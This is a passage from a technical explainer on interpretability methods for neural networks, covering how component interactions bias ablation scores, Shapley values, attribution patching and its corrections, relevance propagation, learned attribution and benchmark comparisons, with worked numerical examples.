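Denoising misses different heads, the ones that detect the repeated name. Restoring one of them in a prompt without a repeated name has almost no effect, because the later heads still get too little information. This is the AND-gate problem described in the section on activation patching. Noising ranks all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them there (head 5.5, in 19th place).

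Choosing very similar prompts reduces the disagreement but can make both methods miss a mechanism. If the names are only swapped, the contrasting prompt still repeats a name, so the heads that detect repetition change less. Noising then ranks none of the four Induction heads in the top 26. A small interaction is reassuring only if the prompts still differ in the behaviour under study.

A negative interaction doesn't identify backups either. The four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers all have negative interactions, but three of them barely respond when the Name Mover Heads are removed. The effect of another backup head, 10.2, rises from 0.05 to 0.31 after that removal, although its interaction with the model as a whole is only −0.07. A single number for a head's interaction with the rest of the model can't show which other heads it depends on, and finding that out requires removing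 heads together.

### Removing components in groups

For a group, the exact effect is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every pair, every triple and so on:

$$m(x)-m(x\mid\text{remove }S) = \sum_{i\in S} C(i) + \sum_{i<j} I_{ij} + \sum_{i<j<k} I_{ijk} + \cdots$$

The interaction $I_{ij}$ between two components is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts that give the year a war began and have the model predict the year it ended. Ablating MLP block 1 lowered the model's preference for later years by 0.374, and ablating block 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so the interaction was 0.216, the amount by which the separate tests understated the joint effect.

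Interactions can also make a larger ablation less harmful. On the indirect-object task, replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the outputs of only the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. These heads support the correct name when the circuit is intact, but push towards the wrong one when the circuit's outputs are replaced.

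An exact account of $n$ components requires measuring all $2^n$ subsets. That is 8 measurements for three components, about 67 million for 26 heads and about $2\times10^{43}$ for 144. Testing only pairs of the 144 heads would take 10,296 joint ablations, but it would miss any effect that appears only when three or more heads are absent.

Researchers can instead test a few groups chosen for a reason, as Wang and colleagues did with their classes of heads. But a group whose effects add up may still leave out components that matter. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the separate effects of the three Name Mover Heads sum to 0.30, close to their joint effect of 0.28, but the backups hide most of the damage in both cases. When the group also included the backups, its effects were strongly non-additive.

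Another approach is to remove many random groups of components and fit the additive model that best predicts the results. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, did this for an image classifier with 22,720 filters, removing 5% of them at a time. On new random groups, predictions from the fitted scores had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.34 for scores from removing one filter at a time. This classifier was not a Transformer, but the method also produced predictive scores for a vision Transformer, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

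The fitted scores do better partly because they measure each component's average effect while others are also missing. That effect, measured with 5% of the network's parts removed, may differ from the component's effect in the intact network. With a correlation of 0.65, even the best additive model explains only about 42% of the variance.

Whether interactions between components matter depends on the purpose. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* fits an additive model to the results of removing random groups of heads and treats all interactions as noise. This is enough to find heads important for mathematics, but the same paper's comparison of two slower searches shows the problems interactions can cause. One search ranks the heads of Llama-3.1-8B by their single effects and removes the top five. The other remeasures every remaining head after each removal.

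| Task | Fall in accuracy, ranked once | Fall in accuracy, ranked after each removal |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Code | 17.0 | 20.0 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 |

Measuring again found a more damaging set on every task, most clearly for swearing. *ProxySPEX* (2025) models the interactions explicitly. It removed random sets of heads from three-layer sections of the same model and measured its accuracy on history questions. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in deeper layers. Deleting heads based on these results left the model more accurate than deleting heads based on an additive fit.

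### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a network, the players are components and the payoff $v(S)$ is the output measure when only the components in $S$ are intact. The method starts with everything removed, restores the components one at a time in some order, and credits each with the change it causes. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

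$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ components, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in $S$ come before $i$.

On input A in the two-carrier example, each carrier's share of the readout is 2.6, the same as its score from zeroing. The results differ if the payoff is 1 when the network answers "A" and 0 otherwise. The carrier restored first changes the answer and gets a credit of 1, and the other gets 0. Each carrier's Shapley value is therefore 0.5, but zeroing either one alone gives a score of 0 and so misses its contribution.

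But suppose the network answers "A" only when both carriers are present. The carrier restored last then gets all the credit, and each still averages 0.5, even though removing one carrier changes the answer in this network and does nothing in the original. A Shapley value therefore can't show whether components replace each other or depend on each other. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* and suggest analyzing pairs of components separately.

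Shapley values always sum to the difference in output between the intact network and the fully ablated one. The averaging guarantees this sum, so it isn't evidence that the network is additive. In the original example, the two shares of 0.5 add up to 1, but subtracting one of them doesn't predict the result of removing that carrier. The averaging also guarantees that components with identical effects in every combination get equal shares, and that a component that never changes the output gets zero.

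Exact values are practical to compute for games with very few players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the contribution of one attention head among its queries, keys and values. Each of these three players comes from either a clean prompt or a contrasting one, so there are only eight combinations.

Dixit and colleagues applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model in which every layer has eight alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and uses two of them for each token. Its 256 experts have $2^{256}$ possible combinations, so they sampled 1,000 orders at random. This still took almost nine days on one A100 GPU.

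Dixit and colleagues calculated shares from simple arithmetic problems and tested them on GSM8K, where the intact model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest shares lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single expert with a high share. Removing the 40 with the highest shares lowered accuracy to zero. The ranking therefore separated important experts from dispensable ones, though Dixit and colleagues note that it doesn't explain how each expert makes its contribution.

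The averaging also makes a component's share harder to interpret as a fact about the model in normal use. A component is equally likely to come at any place in the order, so on average half of the others are missing when the method measures its effect. Many of the measurements therefore come from networks too damaged to do the task. Shapley values may also predict the effects of particular removals poorly. *ProxySPEX* cites earlier tests on words and other parts of the input in which Shapley-based scores predicted the output under partial masking less accurately than a constant guess.

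## Can contributions be estimated without a run for every component?

Exact scores require many runs even when a researcher tests components one at a time. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads to patch, but Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron values in the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each value would take a separate run. Other methods use less compute by estimating all the scores together. Some use gradients from a few runs, and others learn from a limited number of ablations.

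### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces the patched runs with a gradient. The gradient $\nabla_c m$ is the rate at which the output measure $m$ changes when component $c$ changes slightly. If that rate held all the way from the clean value $c$ to the contrasting value $\tilde c$, the output in the patched run would be

$$m(\tilde c) \approx m(c) + (\tilde c - c)\cdot\nabla_c m(c)$$

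Subtracting this from $m(c)$ gives an estimate of the contribution score:

$$C(c) \approx (c-\tilde c)\cdot\nabla_c m(c)$$

Suppose a head outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 3) on the contrasting one, and the gradient of the logit difference is (0.5, −0.25). The outputs differ by (2, −2), so the estimated score is 2 × 0.5 + (−2) × (−0.25) = 1.5.

One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives both values of every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Three passes therefore replace 144 patched runs in GPT-2 small, or 2.7 billion in the Chinchilla example. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula is a rediscovery of input × gradient, one of the methods AtMan was compared with.

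The formula estimates the effect of noising because its gradient comes from the clean run. Taking the gradient from the contrasting run estimates the effect of denoising. In the earlier example with output $M + R - 0.9MR$, the gradient with respect to $M$ is 0.1 on the clean prompt and 1 on the contrasting one, which are exactly the two patching effects. The estimate is exact here because the output is linear in $M$ when $R$ is fixed. Real components usually feed into nonlinear functions, so their estimates are usually approximate.

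### Saturated softmax

The softmax causes the largest errors in attribution patching. Suppose a head gives two tokens attention scores of 6 and 0, so the first has a weight of 0.998. Patching the head's query lowers the score of 6 to 0, and the weight falls by 0.498, to 0.5. The gradient of the weight at the clean score is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015 and misses nearly the whole effect.

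If the clean score were 0 and the contrasting score 6, the gradient would be 0.25 and the predicted change 1.5, three times too large. Overestimates do less harm than underestimates when the researcher then patches the highest-ranked components exactly, because patching reveals the overestimates but underestimated components are ranked too low to be patched.

Kramár and colleagues correct the problem by calculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for what comes after. If $\alpha_k$ is the clean weight on position $k$ and $\tilde\alpha_k$ is the weight after patching a query, the estimate becomes

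$$C(\text{query}) \approx \sum_k (\alpha_k-\tilde\alpha_k)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \alpha_k}$$

In the example, the formula now starts from the true fall of 0.498. A similar calculation works for keys. Correcting all the queries and keys in the model takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

### Cancelling effects

Small errors can also hide a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 5 to the output directly and later layers subtract 4.5 in response, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the response by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value. The late MLP layers that counteract earlier components, described in the section on self-repair, can cause this kind of near-cancellation.

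The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. If the model in the example has ten layers and the response comes from a single later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.05. The result is 5.4/9 = 0.6, which is large enough to notice.

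The score of 0.6 is close to the true value of 0.5 only by chance. GradDrop would give almost the same score to a component whose effects cancelled perfectly, so it is better for choosing which components to test exactly than for measuring their contributions.

Some evidence suggests that cancellation causes these misses. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons that GradDrop recovered most clearly. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so something else must have caused the miss, perhaps two indirect effects that cancelled.

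### How many components does it miss?

Attribution patching with both corrections is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The components were either single neurons or each head's query, key, value and output, at each token position. They ranked the components by their estimated effects, measured their exact effects by patching them in that order, and counted the forward passes needed to find the most important ones.

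Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative tested, including patching components in random order, in fixed blocks and in random subsets. It performed only slightly worse when the two prompts were unrelated text. It missed a small minority of components, some of which AtP\* found. For attention, most of AtP\*'s improvement came from the softmax correction.

The extra backward passes aren't always worth computing. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts already reduces it. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommend the softmax correction alone for attention and the plain method for neurons. They are less confident about whole layers, where the change is larger and curvature can cause more error.

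To check for remaining misses, they patch random subsets of components and compare the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component outside the top of the ranking. The check assumes that effects are roughly additive. If each component enters a subset with probability $p$, pairwise interactions bias a component's estimate by $p$ times the sum of its interactions with the others, so smaller subsets reduce the bias.

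These results concern only the order of the components. Kramár and colleagues did not test how closely the estimated sizes match the exact ones, so an AtP\* score shouldn't replace a measured effect. Their scores also use absolute values, so they don't show whether a component helped or hurt.

### Integrated gradients

Another way to deal with curvature is to measure the gradient at several points between the two prompts and average the results. Integrated gradients does this along a straight line between the prompts' embeddings, $\tilde x$ and $x$. With $K$ steps, the version commonly used for internal components is

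$$C(c) \approx (c-\tilde c)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_c m\big(x^{(i)}\big), \qquad x^{(i)} = \tilde x + \tfrac{i}{K}(x-\tilde x)$$

With one step, this is attribution patching. In the softmax example, moving the score from 0 to 6 changes the weight by 0.498. The estimate is 0.015 with one step, 0.35 with five and 0.47 with thirty. Arora and colleagues note that the mathematically correct formula multiplies each gradient by the component's change over that step rather than by its total change, but the two versions agree closely in practice.

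Integrated gradients does not specifically address cancellation, although more accurate gradients leave smaller errors for it to magnify. It also measures something slightly different from patching, because the whole prompt changes along the path and so every component changes at once. In the example with $M + R - 0.9MR$, the average gradient for $M$ is 0.55, which lies between the noising effect of 0.1 and the denoising effect of 1. $R$ also gets 0.55, and together they account for the full change of 1.1.

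Each step needs another forward and backward pass. A variant called expected gradients uses one random point on the line for each pair of prompts and relies on averaging over many pairs, so it needs little more computation than attribution patching.

### Relevance propagation through attention

Gradient methods treat everything after a component as one function. Relevance propagation instead works backwards through one operation at a time, dividing the output among the inputs to each. The amounts it hands out are called relevances, and ideally their sum stays the same at every layer. In a linear layer, where input $i$ adds $z_{ij}=x_iW_{ij}$ to output $j$, the rule is

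$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

If two inputs add 6 and 4 to an output of 10, their relevances are 6 and 4. The output would fall by the same amounts if each input were set to zero on its own, so in a purely linear network relevance equals the leave-one-out effect.

An attention head multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the values are 1 and 6, so the head outputs 0.8 + 1.2 = 2. CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed and gives the two values relevances of 0.8 and 1.2. AttnLRP, which beat AtMan on deletion tests, splits each product's relevance equally between the weight and the value, so the two values get 0.4 and 0.6, and so do the two weights.

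AttnLRP then passes the weights' relevance back through the softmax to the attention scores $s_i$, using a first-order approximation:

$$R_{s_i} = s_i\Big(R_{\alpha_i}-\alpha_i\sum_k R_{\alpha_k}\Big)$$

With scores of 1.39 and 0, the first token's relevance is 1.39 × (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.55 and the second's is 0. The negative sign makes sense because attention to the first token takes weight from a token with a larger value. But the formula also multiplies by the raw score, so adding 1 to both scores changes the relevances to −0.95 and 0.4, even though the attention weights stay the same. AtMan's multiplicative rule has the same weakness.

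### When the order of multiplication matters

You et al. show that equal splitting can give inconsistent results even without a softmax. In their example, a network can compute 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4 or as 2 × (3 × 4), and relevance propagation divides the 24 differently in each case.

| Input | Relevance for (2 × 3) × 4 | Relevance for 2 × (3 × 4) | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
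| 3 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 24 |

In the first case, the 4 gets half of the total and the other two inputs share the rest. In the second, the 2 gets half. Leave-one-out gives every input a score of 24 in both cases, because setting any input to zero makes the product zero. These scores add up to 72, so a method that divides the output of 24 into shares cannot match them.

The researchers found the same dependence on the order of calculation in a small attention network without a softmax that recognised handwritten digits. They compared two versions of the network that had identical weights and outputs but multiplied their matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for one version had a correlation of only 0.79 with its scores for the other, and both sets had almost no correlation with leave-one-out (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave the same scores for both versions, but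 their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so a method that doesn't depend on the order of calculation can still be inaccurate.

In the BERT tests mentioned earlier, where attention rollout did badly, You and colleagues also compared the two propagation rules. The deletion score compares the same two deletion orders as AttnLRP's tests, and higher is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, short reviews | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion score, short reviews | Deletion score, IMDB |
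|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

On short reviews, treating the attention weights as fixed more than doubled the correlation, mostly because of gains in the middle and later layers. You and colleagues attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation to its softmax rule. When attention is spread evenly, the rule's linear approximation gives little information about the effect of removing a word. On IMDB, the two rules performed almost equally well.

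The last column shows that on IMDB, ranking words by their exact leave-one-out effects did less than half as well on cumulative deletion as either propagation rule, so leave-one-out is not the right standard for every purpose. The reason is probably the redundant evidence that also hurt AtMan on film reviews.

A newer method, *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, sends the target token's unembedding vector backwards through the network, with separate routes for queries, keys and values. It needs one forward and one backward pass and no contrasting prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SQuAD v2, its combined score for keeping and deleting the top-ranked tokens was 74.8, compared with 61.6 for integrated gradients. Averaging the last position's attention weights scored 72.4, so a more complex method adds little when the answer is in one place in the text. Its lead was much larger on IMDB, where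 it scored 30.2 and the next best method scored 11.9.

### Learning which attention weights to trust

Raw attention weights can do well on one task and badly on another, partly because heads differ in what they attend to. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model answers a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head attends to the three field-goal distances that appear in the answer, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

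Their method, AT2, is the one described earlier that does its ablations in advance. It has one coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $l$. A source is any piece of the prompt, such as a sentence, and its score is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,a_{lh}(i)$$

where $a_{lh}(i)$ is the attention that the head pays to source $i$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Suppose two heads have coefficients of 2 and 0.1. Source A gets attention of 0.3 and 0.1 from them, and source B gets 0.05 and 0.7. A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.17, although B has the higher average attention.

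Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random sets of sources in the training ablations. They choose the coefficients so that the sum of the remaining sources' scores predicts the probability of the original answer after the removal.

The method uses attention weights only to help predict what an ablation would do, and new ablations can test those predictions. This is a more modest role than in the debate of 2019, which was about whether attention weights explain a prediction by themselves. Because the method uses an additive model, it can't represent two sentences that can each make up for the other's removal. A head's coefficient measures how useful its attention is as a predictor, not how much the head contributes to the answer.

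### Training masks of random size

Ablations can also be used to learn a ranking of components. Mask learning gives each component a mask value between 0 and 1, which sets the mix of its normal output and its output on a contrasting prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to preserve the model's behaviour, while a penalty pushes as many as possible towards 0. Voita and colleagues trained their gates this way, but also let the model's weights change. The penalty is awkward to tune, and each learned set of masks gives a circuit of only one size.

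Arora and colleagues drop the penalty and train for all sizes at once. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a score $s_i$ for each of $N$ components.

1. Set all the scores to 0.
2. Pick a random whole number $k$ from 1 to $N-1$ and a random pair of prompts.
3. Find the number $b_k$ for which the masks $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i+b_k)$ add up to $k$. The function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
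4. Run the model on the clean prompt, replacing each component's output with $\alpha_i$ times its current output plus $1-\alpha_i$ times its value on the contrasting prompt.
5. Measure how well the model keeps the clean answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to improve it.
6. Repeat from step 2, then rank the components by their final scores.

With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the masks are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for $k=1$, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for $k=2$. Raising $k$ raises every mask without changing their order, so the larger circuits contain the smaller ones.

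Arora and colleagues prove that, with plain gradient descent, the method's first update is on average a version of integrated gradients that gives more weight to the middle of the path. Later updates differ because the masks reflect what the method has already learned, so it evaluates each component with the less important ones mostly replaced.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, compares such rankings on 12 combinations of model and task. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are the indirect-object task, addition, subtraction and two kinds of multiple-choice question. A ranking can cover components (heads and MLP blocks) or the connections between them.

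For each circuit size $k$, the benchmark keeps the $k$ highest-ranked parts and gives the rest their values from a contrasting prompt. If $m_k$ is the resulting logit difference, the circuit's faithfulness has the same form as the recovery score in activation patching:

$$F(k) = \frac{m_k-m_0}{m_N-m_0}$$

The benchmark compares circuits with the full model at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's parts, joins the resulting points with straight lines and reports the area under the curve. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score almost exactly 1.

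When Arora and colleagues published their results in September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution led the official leaderboard with an average of 5.6 for connections, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method is very good at finding the parts that support an answer, but a score of 5.6 means that its circuits exaggerate the model's behaviour rather than closely match it. Logit differences have no upper limit, and a circuit's can far exceed the full model's if the circuit leaves out components that oppose the correct answer, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads. The method trains for a large logit difference, so it learns to leave these components out.

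Arora and colleagues point out this flaw themselves. A faithfulness far above 1 at one size can also offset a poor result at another. They add that the area depends mostly on large circuits, since sizes from 50% to 100% account for half of it and sizes up to 1% for less than a hundredth. A random ranking scores about 0.25 just because faithfulness has to climb from about 0 at the 50% mark to 1 at the end, adding a triangle of area 0.5 × 1/2.

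They therefore propose a second measure, compactness. It uses the percentage of cases in which the circuit scores the correct answer above the contrasting one, which can't exceed 100%, and gives equal weight to equal ratios of circuit size. The table shows averages on the public validation set for rankings of whole components.

| Method | Area under the faithfulness curve | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
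| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| Older mask learning, better of two methods on each measure | 1.48 | 0.36 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching, noising | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, signed | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Exact patching, denoising | 0.28 | 0.06 |

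Using ten gradients instead of one nearly tripled the area, but using thirty brought no further gain. Matryoshka Attribution and the weak gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly, and their rankings differed mostly for MLP blocks.

Exact noising did worse than several approximations that take less compute, and exact denoising barely beat a random ranking. This is probably because components interact. A ranking has to work when most of the network is missing, but each patching score describes one change to an otherwise intact run. Even a perfect estimate of patching effects would therefore not give the best circuits. Much of Matryoshka Attribution's advantage comes from training on the task that the benchmark tests. Without that training, it scored 1.33, about the same as integrated gradients.

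Its lead is also smaller by the stricter measure, and disappears for connections. For connections, the default method had a larger area than ten-step integrated gradients on the validation set (6.59 compared with 1.61), but a lower compactness (0.83 compared with 0.94). Picking small values of $k$ more often during training raised its compactness to 0.92.

AtP\* and plain attribution patching performed almost equally here, with areas differing by at most 0.03 on the eight tasks where both have results. The benchmark ranks whole heads rather than separate queries and keys, so AtP\*'s softmax correction probably has little to fix. Using absolute values instead of signed ones mattered much more, raising attribution patching's score from 0.25 to 0.77 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small.

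Some of the learned rankings carry over to related tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rankings for subtraction, addition and calculations with months all put the same two heads near the top, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16. A ranking learned on one of these tasks also yielded good circuits for the others.

### Costs compared

The number of passes in the table is for one pair of prompts unless stated otherwise. The memory column assumes no gradient checkpointing.

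| Method | Passes | Memory | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One forward pass per component, plus two | About that of a forward pass | Nothing; it measures the effect of each patch |
| Attribution patching | Two forward, one backward | All layers' activations | The effect of each patch, by a straight line |
| AtP\* | Up to two more forward passes and one backward pass per layer | All layers' activations | The same, with fewer components missed |
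| Integrated gradients | About $K$ forward and $K$ backward | All layers' activations, one step at a time | Each component's share of the change from one prompt to the other |
| Relevance propagation | One forward, one backward, no contrasting prompt | All layers' activations | Each input's or component's share of the output |
| AT2 | Many ablations in training, then none for a new prompt | Attention weights | The effect of removing each source from the prompt |
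| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 training steps for components or 5,000 for connections, each with one backward pass | All layers' activations, plus a score for each part | One ranking of the parts for a whole task |
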